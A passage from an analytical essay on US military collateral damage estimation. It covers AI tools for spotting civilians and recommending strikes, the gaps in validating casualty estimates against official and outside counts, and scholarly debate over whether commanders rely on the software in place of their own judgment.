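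DOT&E describes the goal as "targeting at scale". It does not define or quantify the phrase, but says elsewhere that the tools should provide the speed, scale and precision needed to win a major war. In fiscal year 2025, the JTCG/ME's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages. The most visible operations were two campaigns against the Houthis in Yemen and the June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites. US forces used about 3,600 weapons across the three operations.

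For that year's operations, the JTCG/ME itself produced only seven *reach-back* packages (analyses that specialists at home prepare for forces in the field), or about one for every seventy strike packages. The comparison is rough, because one analysis may cover several targets and other centers, such as the one at Dahlgren, do their own analyses. Still, the ratio fits the trend that Bugsplat began.

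DOT&E counted about 26,000 people for fiscal year 2023 and reported more than 18,000 accounts for fiscal year 2025. Because one figure counts people and the other counts accounts, the difference is not necessarily a decline. Both figures cover all of the JTCG/ME's products, including an air combat simulator, and include laboratories and weapons buyers, so neither shows how many people estimate collateral damage.

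### What analysts still do with tables and worksheets

The Joint Targeting School lets students take its practical exam in damage estimation with either an electronic worksheet or a calculator. Students who use a calculator get 105 minutes instead of 90. The school evidently thinks that automating the arithmetic saves about a seventh of the time. Students spend the rest reading the image, choosing the correct table and deciding what each building is.

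The students also work through 28 practice exercises in 11.5 hours, using printed hazard radii and separate worksheets for aimpoints and casualties. The Joint Targeting School's 2021 syllabus already put the hour on automation after the exams, and the lesson's description was the same in 2026, although new software had come out in those five years. Software training is also available from the JTCG/ME, which ran 24 classes and events on its products, including training on DIEE, for more than 450 students in fiscal year 2025.

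Those 25-minute exercises help explain why the Pentagon wants more automation. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who objected to strict casualty cutoffs, expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At the students' pace, 1,000 estimates would take about 410 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 51 analysts. Completing 10,000 in a shift would take more than 500 analysts. Experienced staff using DCiDE would be much faster, and many targets in such a war might be far from civilians. But software cannot shorten the commander's judgment in the same way. A commander who spent one minute on each of 1,000 strikes would need almost 17 hours.

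Much of the analyst's remaining work is interpretation. Under the 2015 rules, an analyst can't ignore even a small building unless it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house with no roof. A trained imagery analyst should make that decision "if time permits". Tents count as outdoor areas because canvas does not stop fragments. If nobody knows how many people live in them, the analyst uses the population density for poor rural housing. Someone must also note whether a canal is dry. A program can apply each of these rules instantly once a person has identified the object.

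The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted computers to help find protected sites. They asked commands to add the exact outlines of hospitals, schools and similar places to the central database, along with how long people were expected to occupy them, partly to make automated tools more efficient. Software can quickly compare a hazard area with thousands of stored outlines, but it finds only sites that somebody has already recorded. Analysts still had to search the imagery for civilian objects that were not in the database.

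### AI that looks for civilians

Palantir has tried to extend that search. The company has played a key role in Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting and intelligence system. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes two relevant tools that Palantir engineers demonstrated in Washington in June 2025.

One tool, the Collateral Concern Check, requires operators to search for civilian sites within a set distance of a proposed target. The search always includes the military's global list of places it must not strike. The customer decides what other data to include, how far to search and how many checks to require before an attack. The tool searches lists by distance, which does not need AI. Its main value is that operators can't skip it. A commander who sets a short distance and uses only an old list could still pass every check but fail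 to find a new clinic nearby.

Target Workbench, an application the Air Force uses, adds optional AI tools that can search material that is hard to go through by hand, such as video, photographs, social media posts and PDF reports from aid workers. Palantir also sees a use for location data from mobile phones. The software flags possible civilians, including people passing through, and the user confirms or rejects each finding. Confirmed findings can go into later collateral concern checks.

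This could help with two weaknesses of the joint methodology, since it might reveal passers-by and people who are not where the standard population table puts them, such as families sheltering in a school.

To estimate casualties, the Level 5 formula needs a number of people, but a phone signal shows only that a phone is there. A family may share one phone, and young children may have none, so four signals from a building could mean four people or twenty. An analyst would need some way to estimate the number of people from the signals, and the engineers did not describe one.

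The confirmation step also protects better against false alarms than against omissions. A user can reject a shadow that the software mistook for a person, but can't confirm a family that the software never displayed. Before the 2017 strike in west Mosul, for example, bad weather prevented video surveillance, so AI could have found signs of the civilians only in other sources, if any existed. A blank result is therefore weak evidence that a building is empty, especially if the area has few phones, cameras or aid workers.

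The public evidence for Palantir's AI is a demonstration, which doesn't show that the AI changed any strikes. The magazine confirms that the Air Force uses Target Workbench, but it doesn't confirm that crews have used the optional AI to find civilians in combat. The engineers also didn't describe a connection to DCiDE. DOT&E's examples of systems that exchange data with DIEE include WARPATH and an intelligence database, but not Maven. In the same report, DOT&E mentions AI only for a program that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. Maven may be connected to the official estimate, but these accounts don't document a connection.

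### AI that recommends strikes

In June 2025 the Air Force's 805th Combat Training Squadron, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, also tested an AI tool meant to give "real-time recommendations to dynamic targeting teams". The aim was to reduce the teams' mental load and shorten the time from finding a target to assessing the strike. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the test does not report whether the recommendations took civilian harm into account.

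Targeting software could rank targets by military value and then filter them by estimated civilian harm, or it could include the collateral damage estimate in the ranking. The second approach sounds safer, but it requires somebody to decide how much military value a casualty should cancel out.

Suppose a hypothetical target A has a military value of 10 and an estimate of two civilian casualties, while target B has a value of 6 and an estimate of zero. If each casualty subtracts *w* points, A scores 10 − 2*w* and B scores 6, so A ranks first if *w* is less than 2 and B ranks first if it is more. Choosing *w* is much like the proportionality judgment that the law leaves to commanders. A commander who received only the ranking might not know that someone had already made that choice. There is no public evidence that the tool at Nellis uses a formula like this, but any ranking that combines harm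 with advantage has to weigh them somehow.

Palantir's engineers said their software only informs decisions, which a human should make. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group, agreed that humans should remain accountable. She thought AI might improve the military's record, but saw a tension between the speed it offers and the time needed to understand who lives near a target.

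She pointed to Israel's war in Gaza, where a Washington Post investigation found that the army had used AI to generate targets after working through its prewar list. The army also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for a senior Hamas operative from one to 15. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and that those decisions comply with the law. If the report is right, the supply of targets and the number of civilian deaths the army would accept both changed, so the death toll alone can't show how much the AI contributed.

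Deptula welcomed the new tools but doubted that technology had been the main obstacle. He said planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty of no collateral damage. Better detection might give a cautious commander the confidence to approve a strike sooner, but it can't provide complete certainty, so the delay would probably remain under that rule. He also thought such tools would be of little use in a war with China, whose commanders would be in deep bunkers away from civilians. A defense official who spoke to the magazine was less reassured, because jamming could send weapons off course, and thought that relying on speed would put civilians at much higher risk.

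### Proposals for new kinds of estimate

Spink also suggested using AI to improve the calculations. Models could account more fully for local building materials and terrain, and forecast how a weapon would damage civilian infrastructure. Such a forecast might have helped in al-Nasiriyya in 2003, where an attack on the power supply contributed to a water crisis that extended far beyond any blast radius.

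*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a more formal model for assessing collateral damage from attacks on an enemy's AI system. The AI is the target, not a tool for estimating the damage from airstrikes. The attacker may use malware, electronic jamming or physical force.

A hazard radius is of little use for estimating collateral damage from a cyberattack. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that they had no joint method for making such estimates. They noted that a physical distance of a thousand miles might matter less than the number of network links between the target and a civilian system. They told commands to develop a repeatable method based on the same five questions that analysts ask about bombs.

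Maathuis and Cools offer a structured vocabulary, or *ontology*, with rules that a computer can apply. Its four parts are types of things, their attributes, the relationships between them, and the particular things in a given case. The user describes how long the effects might last, how far they might spread, what kind of harm they would do, and how likely and severe that harm would be. One rule calls for measures to reduce the damage if the harm is "Severe" and has a probability of at least 0.75.

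An official could trace which values triggered such a rule, which is harder to do with many machine-learning systems. But like the casualty cutoff value, the rule's cutoff creates a sharp boundary. A 75 percent chance of severe disruption at one hospital would trigger the rule, while a 74 percent chance at ten hospitals would not.

In an invented case used to demonstrate the model, an attacker uses malware against an enemy's AI decision-support system, which shares computing infrastructure with civilian hospitals. The model represents this link and flags possible outages at the hospitals. Someone first has to know that the link exists, just as an analyst using DCiDE has to know that a family is living in the shop.

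## What validation showed and what it left untested

People who call DCiDE accurate may be referring to the physics behind its estimates or to its casualty numbers. The Pentagon has spent years testing the physics, but there is much less public evidence on how the casualty estimates compare with the number of people killed and injured in US strikes.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

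The apartment block in the earlier worked example helps show how the checks differ. At night, 18 people were in the part of the block inside the hazard area. Multiplying 18 by a casualty factor of 0.25 gave an estimate of 4.5, which the analyst rounded up to 5.

- **Verification** means checking that the software does what its designers intended. Does it multiply 18 by 0.25 and round up?
- **Validation** means comparing the model with reality. Would the bomb really injure or kill about a quarter of the people in that part of the block?
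- **Accreditation** is an official decision that a model or table is acceptable for a stated use. Officials may accept a model with known gaps because planners need an answer and have nothing better.
- **Accuracy in war** is how well the estimates match the harm that actual strikes do. It depends on the physics, but also on whether 18 people were at home and whether the bomb hit the right building.

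Under the 2009 rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Joint Staff's targets office wrote the policy, checked new data before it entered the method, and oversaw development of automated tools. The JTCG/ME accredited and issued the tables of hazard radii at least twice a year, and approved the tools for calculating or displaying the radii. Neither body's listed duties included comparing casualty estimates with actual casualties.

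An Army analysis center runs the JTCG/ME under guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The main public accounts of this testing come from DOT&E, which has a stake in the program because it also funds it.

Accreditation has affected who approves strikes. In fiscal year 2005, the JTCG/ME published a revised estimation method that used accredited weapons data. DOT&E explained that Central Command needed it to strike high-interest targets quickly without asking for approval from outside the region. A year later, DOT&E's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation Program* described the updated tools as accurate enough for local commanders to approve missions. But a casualty estimate also depends on how many people are present, which accredited weapons data can't provide.

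### Bombs beneath buildings

The JTCG/ME had measured the danger from a bomb's fragments. At Level 4 of the joint methodology, planners generally contain those fragments by exploding the bomb underground or inside the target, but the explosion can then throw out pieces of the building itself. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that nobody had characterized the effects of this debris, although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard to civilians.

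The Department of Defense added $4.534 million to its fiscal year 2018 budget request to improve the estimation method, including work on buried ordnance. The Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, which leads the test program that followed, reported eight tests between July 2020 and May 2021 (NSWCDD 2021). In one, which took more than a year to plan, engineers detonated a 500-pound bomb in the soil beneath a 2,500-square-foot concrete-block building.

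The engineers measure the blast and debris, then use the results to check and improve detailed computer simulations. They need the simulations because they can't test every case. Just four bombs, three depths, three soils and five building types would make 180 combinations. The simulations cover the untested cases, and programmers use them to build the simpler, faster models that run inside DCiDE. Each step can introduce errors, so a close match between a test and a detailed simulation doesn't guarantee that the field software is equally accurate.

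Michael Gallamore, the program's technical lead, told NSWCDD that testing had shown that the faster software's estimates were "very conservative". He said they almost ruled out some missions that crews could probably have carried out. Better physics may therefore lead to more strikes, much as officials had expected Bugsplat to encourage bigger bombs.

If the JTCG/ME cut a radius from 100 meters to 80, for example, the hazard area would shrink by 36 percent. That would correct an error if debris never reached the outer 20 meters, but it would also reduce the margin for a bomb that goes badly off course. Evidence that a radius is too long for debris therefore doesn't establish that the whole estimate is too cautious.

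In fiscal year 2023, according to DOT&E, the program's testers studied how a munition penetrates the ground and what happens when it explodes there. They also detonated one beneath a two-story building at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The JTCG/ME completed updates to the radius tables that year, "reducing their error margins". By fiscal year 2025, DOT&E reported, the testers were studying explosions so deep that they leave a closed cavity without breaking the surface.

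Engineers can use such tests to measure the weight, speed and spread of debris, as well as the blast pressure, the crater and the shock through the ground. DOT&E lists these measurements but publishes neither the distances nor the gaps between predicted and measured results. Outsiders can therefore see that validation is under way but can't tell how well the models have performed.

### What the 2009 method left out

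The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not claim that the method would match results in combat. They wrote in 2009 that it "does not predict the actual outcome of weapon employment", and blamed the difference mainly on battlefield conditions, unreliable weapons and imperfect intelligence. Besides blast-driven debris, they said the method did not account for:

- weapons that malfunction;
- mistakes in delivery, or crews who change their tactics on their own judgment;
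- passers-by and vehicles whose presence nobody could reasonably predict;
- the rounds that artillery crews fire to mark a target or adjust their aim.

The radii included the ordinary scatter of bombs around an aimpoint but excluded larger delivery errors, such as a crew releasing a bomb on the wrong coordinates. The tables assumed soft soil and flat or rolling ground. The Joint Chiefs warned that weapons might behave differently in deserts and on hard soil, which mattered for forces fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

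Joint Staff slides from November 2009 repeat the main exclusions. The slides became public in a lawsuit over targeted killing, as an exhibit to the *Declaration of Jonathan Manes* (2010). They describe the method as computer modeling backed by weapons tests and "direct combat observations". Modelers had therefore used some evidence from real strikes. But if they adjust a model to fit certain strikes, they need different strikes to test it.

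The list of exclusions does not mention misidentified targets, which the Joint Chiefs had blamed for most collateral damage incidents.

### The under-1-percent figure

The best-known statistic in the method's favor comes from a law professor at Pepperdine University, McNeal, in *Guest Post*. He wrote that civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 percent of Central Command's preplanned operations that followed the method. He broke those cases down by cause:

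| Cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Failure to identify the target correctly | 70% |
| Weapon malfunction | 22% |
| A decision that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm | 8% |

If these figures are right, 92 percent of the cases came from misidentification or malfunction, neither of which the method's calculations covered. Defenders can fairly reply that the calculations prevented other cases. When planners saw a school inside the circle, they changed the bomb or the aimpoint and no incident followed, so we would expect a low rate if the method worked.

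The incident rate would also be low if most targets were far from civilians. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 strikes hurt nobody. A program that always predicted zero casualties would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss all ten strikes that hurt someone. Judging the forecasts requires comparing each estimate with the outcome of that strike, rather than relying on an overall incident rate.

The rate also covers only operations where planners had time to follow the method. McNeal's account suggests that other strikes were more dangerous to civilians. A special operations task force in Afghanistan found that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft hit compounds in support of troops on the ground. Its commander restricted such strikes, and incidents fell sharply.

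In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, McNeal sets the 1 percent figure beside a design goal of less than a 10 percent probability of collateral damage per operation. The two percentages can't be compared, so they don't show that the method did ten times better than its designers required. The 10 percent limit in the 2009 instruction applies to the chance of wounding one person standing at the edge of the hazard radius, not to the share of operations that will hurt someone.

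The list of causes also has no category for a strike that hit the right target but killed civilians nobody knew were there, or for one whose debris flew farther than the tables predicted. Either someone put such cases under another heading, or there were none on record. Records that omit deaths inside buildings would tend to omit these cases.

### Deaths the military did not see

Aerial video often misses people killed indoors because a camera can't see through a collapsed roof. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND review that Congress required, cites a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, assessments made from aerial video missed civilian casualties that ground investigators later found.

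The same problem appeared in the campaign against Islamic State. A 2018 Joint Staff review covered 191 incidents that the military had judged credible, and military sources had identified all but 23. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. If both figures cover the same incidents, the 23 that outsiders found averaged about ten times as many casualties as the rest. McNerney and colleagues explain that military sources are good at spotting a few people hit in the open or in vehicles, but much worse at spotting casualties in buildings.

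Officials then tended to treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nobody had died. They were supposed to accept a report if it was more likely than not that US or coalition action had hurt civilians, but they often wanted proof from military sources. In March 2017, US forces struck a school in the Raqqa area of Syria, believing that 30 Islamic State fighters were using it. The military judged reports of civilian deaths not credible because it had no imagery showing any. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living in the school and that only a few had survived. The military later changed its finding.

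The totals also differ widely. For 2019, the Pentagon acknowledged 21 civilian deaths from US operations in Syria, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. In Afghanistan it counted 108, compared with an outside estimate of 559. Outside groups can overcount, and they don't have the military's strike records, but even their lowest figure for Syria is more than 23 times the official one.

*The American People Need to Know More*, from the US watchdog group POGO, describes a similar gap in Iraq. The coalition said its strikes had killed 466 civilians there since the start of the campaign. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated on the ground for The New York Times Magazine and found a rate of civilian deaths 31 times higher than the official accounts implied.

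Unseen deaths would make McNeal's rate too low. If video showed only 2 of every 21 incidents, a recorded rate of 1 percent would mean a true rate of 10.5 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because there was a reason to investigate the 21 Afghan cases on the ground, and video may show a larger share of ordinary incidents.

McNeal's breakdown of causes could understate the share of misidentifications or the share of cases in which commanders knowingly accepted casualties. Crews are likely to notice a bomb landing in the wrong place, but if they mistake a family for fighters, they may record the dead as fighters. If the military noticed only a quarter of the misidentifications, 100 recorded incidents would correspond to 280 misidentifications instead of 70, and their share would rise from 70 to about 90 percent. If it instead noticed only a quarter of the cases in which commanders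 knowingly accepted casualties, because the victims lay under rubble, the share of those cases would rise from 8 to about 26 percent.

### Comparing estimates with outcomes

In their 2010 Joint Civilian Casualty Study for the military, Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis called for real-world data to validate the estimation tools and process, Defense Daily reported. The study isn't public, but McNerney and colleagues quote its warning that the necessary data did "not exist in an exploitable form".

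Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, repeated the call in 2018 in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*. He and his co-author wrote that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data", and proposed checking the estimates against operational results and adjusting the model wherever it was consistently wrong. They thought this might help commanders as well as civilians, since some estimates could be too high and might be preventing strikes needlessly.

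This check could make the model less accurate if it relies on official counts that are too low. Suppose the model predicts 5 casualties, the strike causes 10, and the military sees 3. Someone comparing the estimate with the official count would conclude that the model was too pessimistic and lower its estimates, when it should have predicted twice as many casualties. Just Security describes this as a vicious cycle, in which undercounting casualties leads to low estimates for later strikes.

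McNerney and colleagues report that since March 2019 commanders have had to order a collateral damage assessment after a strike, at least on paper, and that analysts compare the result with the earlier estimate. The assessment was previously optional. This comparison comes closest to what Sewall and Lewis had asked for, but analysts make it one strike at a time. To improve the model, someone has to pool many comparisons and correct for the missing deaths.

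The records make validation hard. Staff typed some strikes into a log by hand. The official assessments for Iraq and Syria were on a classified network that some members of the civilian casualty team could not access. After the military replaced the system that stored strike video, one official had to fly to another country to get a copy of the old database. One operator told the RAND team that some data was certainly missing, but could not say how much.

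Events can be reconstructed if a commander is willing to commit the resources. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, ten people worked full time to put three days of coalition strikes in order and find out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. Between 2009 and 2012, reviewers in Afghanistan looked for patterns across many investigations, and McNerney and colleagues credit the resulting changes with reducing both the number and the rate of civilian casualties. But those reviewers were looking for the causes of harm, which they could find without checking the casualty formula.

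#### When nobody forecast the harm

Several of the worst cases can't be used to test the formula. Planners made no estimate, even an informal one, for the building hit in the March 2017 strike that killed more than 100 civilians in west Mosul, according to documents cited by Defense Daily. Snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 meters, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were probably not there. Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings systematically caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

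*Mistakes in War* (2024) describes a commander in Syria in 2019 who authorized air strikes after receiving confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Such confirmation sets the number of people in the formula to zero.

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 went wrong at an even earlier step, when the US military misidentified the target. The military first said it had stopped a car bomb. In September it admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and that the driver it had followed was an aid worker.

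That December, The New York Times published the military's own assessments of reported civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State. Marguiles (2025) says in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the newspaper documented multiple errors in those strikes. Sepper reports that Priyanka Motaparthy, co-author of a 2020 study of US military investigations, saw repeated strikes that killed civilians through "misidentification, confirmation bias, conjecture, or supposition" when she discussed the reporting in an interview. The files are strong evidence of how strikes go wrong, but they can't be used to measure how often estimates are wrong, because they cover only strikes that somebody had reported for harming civilians. They leave out strikes that harmed no civilians and deaths that nobody reported.

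RAND's separate study of the battle for Raqqa supports the emphasis on intelligence. It found that conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence were the main causes of civilian casualties, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). The coalition put the death toll at 178, far below other estimates. In *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022), the RAND researchers add that coalition forces focused on each strike's casualty risk and largely ignored the long-term effect on people's livelihoods. Even if every strike's damage estimate had been accurate, the coalition could still have left much of the city uninhabitable.

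### What 90,000 strike products could settle

The JTCG/ME now has far more data than Sewall and Lewis did. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2023 the JTCG/ME automatically collected more than 90,000 "strike products" from the commands responsible for the Middle East, Africa and Europe. These are records about strikes, and one strike can produce several, so the number of strikes may be much smaller. Staff store the records in a repository called JBAR, which users can search on a map. By fiscal year 2025 the JTCG/ME was adding mission reports, graphics, weaponeering data and video from two of the commands, and its developers were working on collecting information from operational chat logs.

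Analysts could use these records to check parts of the method. Counting how often weapons malfunctioned would help test McNeal's 22 percent. They could also measure how far bombs landed from their aimpoints. If the tables are right about delivery error, about 900 of every 1,000 should fall within the stated distance. Analysts could also compare damage to nearby buildings with the Level 4 limit and check whether crews used the bomb and fuze assumed in the estimate.

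To check the casualty estimates, investigators would need to take a random sample of strikes, including ones believed to be harmless, and count the casualties without knowing the estimates. Their counts would have to draw on hospital records, accounts from relatives or aid workers, or site visits. In PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Lewis said that the military could get better counts by combining its own information with that of outside groups. He thought it was trying to do this but could do it better.

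The investigators would also have to compare estimated and actual casualties across groups of strikes, because chance plays a large part in the result of any single strike. For example, if 200 strikes were each estimated to cause 2 casualties, the estimated total would be 400. The estimates would be right on average if the investigators found about 400 casualties, but much too low if they found 900, even if many of the strikes had hurt nobody.

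A casualty estimate can be accurate only because its errors cancel out. Suppose an analyst assumes that 20 people are in a building and that a strike will hurt a quarter of them, for an estimate of 5. If 60 people are actually there and the strike hurts a tenth of them, the true number is 6. The estimate is off by only one, although the assumed headcount was a third of the true one and the assumed casualty factor, the share of people hurt, was two and a half times the true share. In a building where only one of these errors occurred, the estimate could be badly wrong. Investigators therefore need to check the headcount and the casualty factor separately.

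Even a complete repository would contain little evidence about the accuracy of high casualty estimates. McNeal reports that around 2010 the defense secretary or a higher official had to approve any preplanned strike in Afghanistan expected to cause even one civilian casualty. Commanders presumably changed or dropped many such strikes before the original estimates could be compared with actual casualties, so the formula is probably least tested for high estimates, where its answer matters most.

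DOT&E says the repository supports validation of the weaponeering tools, along with training and analysis of how many weapons the military uses. It does not report, either for fiscal year 2023 or in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), that anyone has compared estimated casualties with actual ones. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method using "weapons and strike analysis", so it may have made such comparisons in private. When Defense Daily asked Lewis how effective DCiDE was, he replied that "we don't really have an answer". He blamed the lack of calibration on having no dedicated money and no office responsible for pushing the work forward.

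In 2023 DOT&E linked the recording of strike details to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. Its 2025 description of the repository does not mention the plan. By then the Pentagon's civilian protection center had scrapped its database of civilian harm records, which could have supplied some outcomes to compare with the estimates.

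## How far commanders relied on the output

In early 2003 The Seattle Times quoted Brig. Gen. Charles Dunlap, the senior Air Force lawyer at Langley Air Force Base, on models such as Bugsplat. He called them great tools, but said that some things exist only in a commander's mind, so "we can't abdicate to computers these kinds of decisions". He also said that the tools would leave a record of the options commanders had when they planned an attack, and that commanders who departed from the tools "will need to be able to explain themselves later on".

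Commanders have a reason to follow the model's output even when they doubt it. If something goes wrong, a commander who followed the model has a ready explanation, while one who overruled it has to come up with one, perhaps months later in front of an investigator.

When the estimate is high, a commander who still wants to strike has to justify it, which protects civilians nearby. When it is low, a commander has to justify holding off. Suppose the program estimates zero casualties, but the commander has seen laundry on the roof of a building that analysts marked as empty. If he calls off the strike, he has to explain why the target got away, with only the laundry as evidence against the official estimate. Dunlap presented the record as a way to hold commanders accountable. It can do that, but it also pressures them to accept a low estimate, which is dangerous if the estimate is wrong. Commands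 could reduce this pressure by asking commanders for their reasons whether or not they follow the tool.

### Four kinds of reliance

Relying on an estimate means acting on it without working out the answer independently. Every commander in an air war has to do some of this, since nobody can repeat the weapons tests before each strike. But commanders can use the number in quite different ways, and each would leave different evidence:

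| How the commander uses the estimate | What would show it |
|---|---|
| As one input, weighed along with the target's value and other matters | Commanders refuse some strikes with low estimates, and their decisions vary with the value of the target |
| As settling proportionality | Commanders approve nearly everything under the limit, whatever the target is worth |
| To justify a decision already made | Staff order the estimate after the decision, or change its assumptions but not the attack until the number falls |
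| As a substitute for skill | Officers who have always had the tool judge worse without it than officers who trained without it |

Comparing approval rates for targets of different military value could show how far commanders rely on the casualty estimate. Suppose they review 100 strikes, each with an estimate of eight casualties and a limit of ten. Half the targets are lone sentries and half are missile launchers about to fire. If the commanders approve 45 strikes of each kind, they are relying on the estimate to decide. If they approve 5 strikes on sentries and 45 on launchers, they are weighing the harm against the military gain. To run this test on real decisions, the Pentagon would need records of the strikes that commanders refused as well as the ones they carried out.

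Without such records, most of the evidence comes from officers' statements. Peter Gersten, the officer who described how the cutoff values began, gave examples of three of these uses. A cutoff used to answer lawyers serves as a justification. A general who goes ahead because an estimate of four people is under the cutoff of six is basing the decision on the number alone. When Gersten called his superiors about strikes over the limit, he had decided that other considerations outweighed a high number.

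### What the Joint Chiefs told commanders

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted commanders to treat the estimate as one input among several. In 2009 they wrote that nobody should take its values for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They called the method a balance of science and art. Commanders also had to consider other factors that might outweigh the estimate, including the objectives of the operation, the risk to friendly forces and the rules of engagement. Staff had to tell the commander the assumptions and uncertainties behind each measure for reducing the damage.

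The collateral damage estimation method does not count passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, so commanders at every level could not rely on the estimate alone. They also had to look for gatherings of civilians near the target and keep the attack away from them when possible.

Other passages in the same instruction could encourage a commander to rely on the rating alone. The Joint Chiefs described the method as a way for commanders to comply with the law of war, and wrote that after a low rating it "supports engagement" of the target. A hurried reader could easily conclude that a low rating makes a strike lawful. The Joint Chiefs warned against using the method as the sole reason to delay a strike on a fleeting target, but gave no equally specific warning against using a low rating as the sole reason to go ahead.

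### Emery's argument that calculation displaced judgment

Emery (2019), in *War by Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation in political science, argued that commanders did stop at the number. He put it more bluntly in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Ethics of war* (2019), where he said of the algorithm used in the 2003 bombing of Iraq, "It turned ethics into a keystroke." His argument has roughly five premises:

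1. Fighting justly requires *due care*. Soldiers must make a positive effort to spare civilians and accept some risk to themselves in doing so.
2. Due care takes practical judgment about the situation at hand, which a formula can't supply.
3. Estimation software turns this judgment into a calculation and buries human assumptions in the code.
4. Commanders believe the result is objective, so they can run the program and feel that they have taken due care.
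5. They then see any civilian deaths as accidents, which makes it easier to approve strikes that will cause them.

He concludes that the software weakens the restraint it is supposed to support.

His model of due care is a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War. Richards was clearing cellars in a French village. The safe way was to throw a bomb in before looking, but he knew that some cellars had civilians in them. He and another man shouted down one cellar twice and heard nothing. They were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. She and her family had been too frightened to answer. If German soldiers had been down there, the shouting could have got Richards killed.

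Other scholars share parts of Emery's view. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, writes that militaries now use a calculation when deciding how much civilian harm is permissible. Christensen (2020), in *The limits of destruction*, argues that detailed predictions take civilian deaths out of politics, and that the US armed forces have helped define the limits of their own destructiveness. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries that commanders will let AI become "a pretext for surrendering" their judgment. Emery goes further and claims that this surrender of judgment has largely happened already.

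### Testing the premises

#### Due care and practical judgment

The military's rules are closer to Emery's first two premises than he suggests. The Joint Chiefs described their method as balancing risks to the mission, to friendly forces and to civilians, and acknowledged that restrictions that protect civilians can put the attackers in more danger. A crew that flies a more dangerous heading to keep fragments away from a school accepts that danger to protect civilians, much as a soldier does by shouting a warning into a cellar before attacking it.

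The comparison also shows that a damage model can't replace finding out who is inside a building. Richards saved the family because he shouted before throwing his bomb and learned they were there. Knowing more about the bomb's effects would not have helped him. In an air campaign, the closest equivalent to shouting is watching a building to see who goes in and out. A commander who skips this step, even with an excellent damage model, is acting as Richards would have if he had thrown the bomb without shouting first.

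The second premise is undisputed, since the Joint Chiefs left commanders to judge proportionality. The disagreement is about whether commanders actually made that judgment.

#### Assumptions in the code

The third premise fits some of the programs better than others. Bugsplat mapped where a bomb's effects would reach, and planners had other models for casualties. Emery introduces Bugsplat as a statistical program that estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, and treats it as another name for the older Collateral Damage Estimation Tool, though he later separates the two. He reports that planners ran the older tool on more than 400 targets in the Kosovo campaign, and that it took several hours because it modeled the surroundings in three dimensions. He quotes Capt. Mary Cohen as saying that one benefit of Bugsplat was that it was "far simpler to use".

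A picture leaves more to the planner's judgment than a number does. A planner who sees a school under one wing of the footprint still has to decide what to do about it. Emery's "keystroke" better describes the later Level 5 procedure, in which an analyst compares a casualty total with a fixed cutoff.

Hidden assumptions are a problem, but commanders who rely on instinct have them too. Anyone who has read the 2009 instruction can dispute its casualty factor of 0.25, but they can't examine a general's private sense of how many people a bomb usually hurts.

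#### Did commanders think the output was objective?

Officers disagreed in 2003 about how much to trust the software. Emery relies on Brig. Gen. Kelvin Coppock, who was confident that planners could hit the targets they wanted without causing collateral damage. Emery later attributes to him a broader claim than The Seattle Times printed, that technology can "eliminate collateral damage". Dunlap had reservations about depending on the models, and the Central Command official who briefed reporters before the invasion denied that the process was a science. The views of three officials don't show what most commanders believed, but they do show that not everyone considered the software objective.

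There is better evidence that commanders could tick a box without exercising due care, in Gersten's example and in the 2009 checklist, which had no box for proportionality.

But people can also treat a precaution as a formality without any software. Emery reports that US soldiers in Fallujah sometimes broke windows and threw grenades into houses without checking who was inside. They reasoned that the city's residents had been warned to leave, so anyone still there was a combatant. The warning made the soldiers feel that they had done their duty, and any completed procedure, such as a legal review or a leaflet drop, can have this effect. The software may make it worse by producing an official-looking number, but people would still be tempted to treat a completed procedure as enough without it.

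#### Tommy Franks and the thirty attacks

Emery's main evidence for the fifth premise is a story about Gen. Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq. Emery takes it from a book by the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. On the first day of the war, staff reportedly told Franks that 22 of 30 planned attacks would each kill more than 30 civilians, or more than 660 in total. Franks is supposed to have replied, "Go ahead, we're doing all 30."

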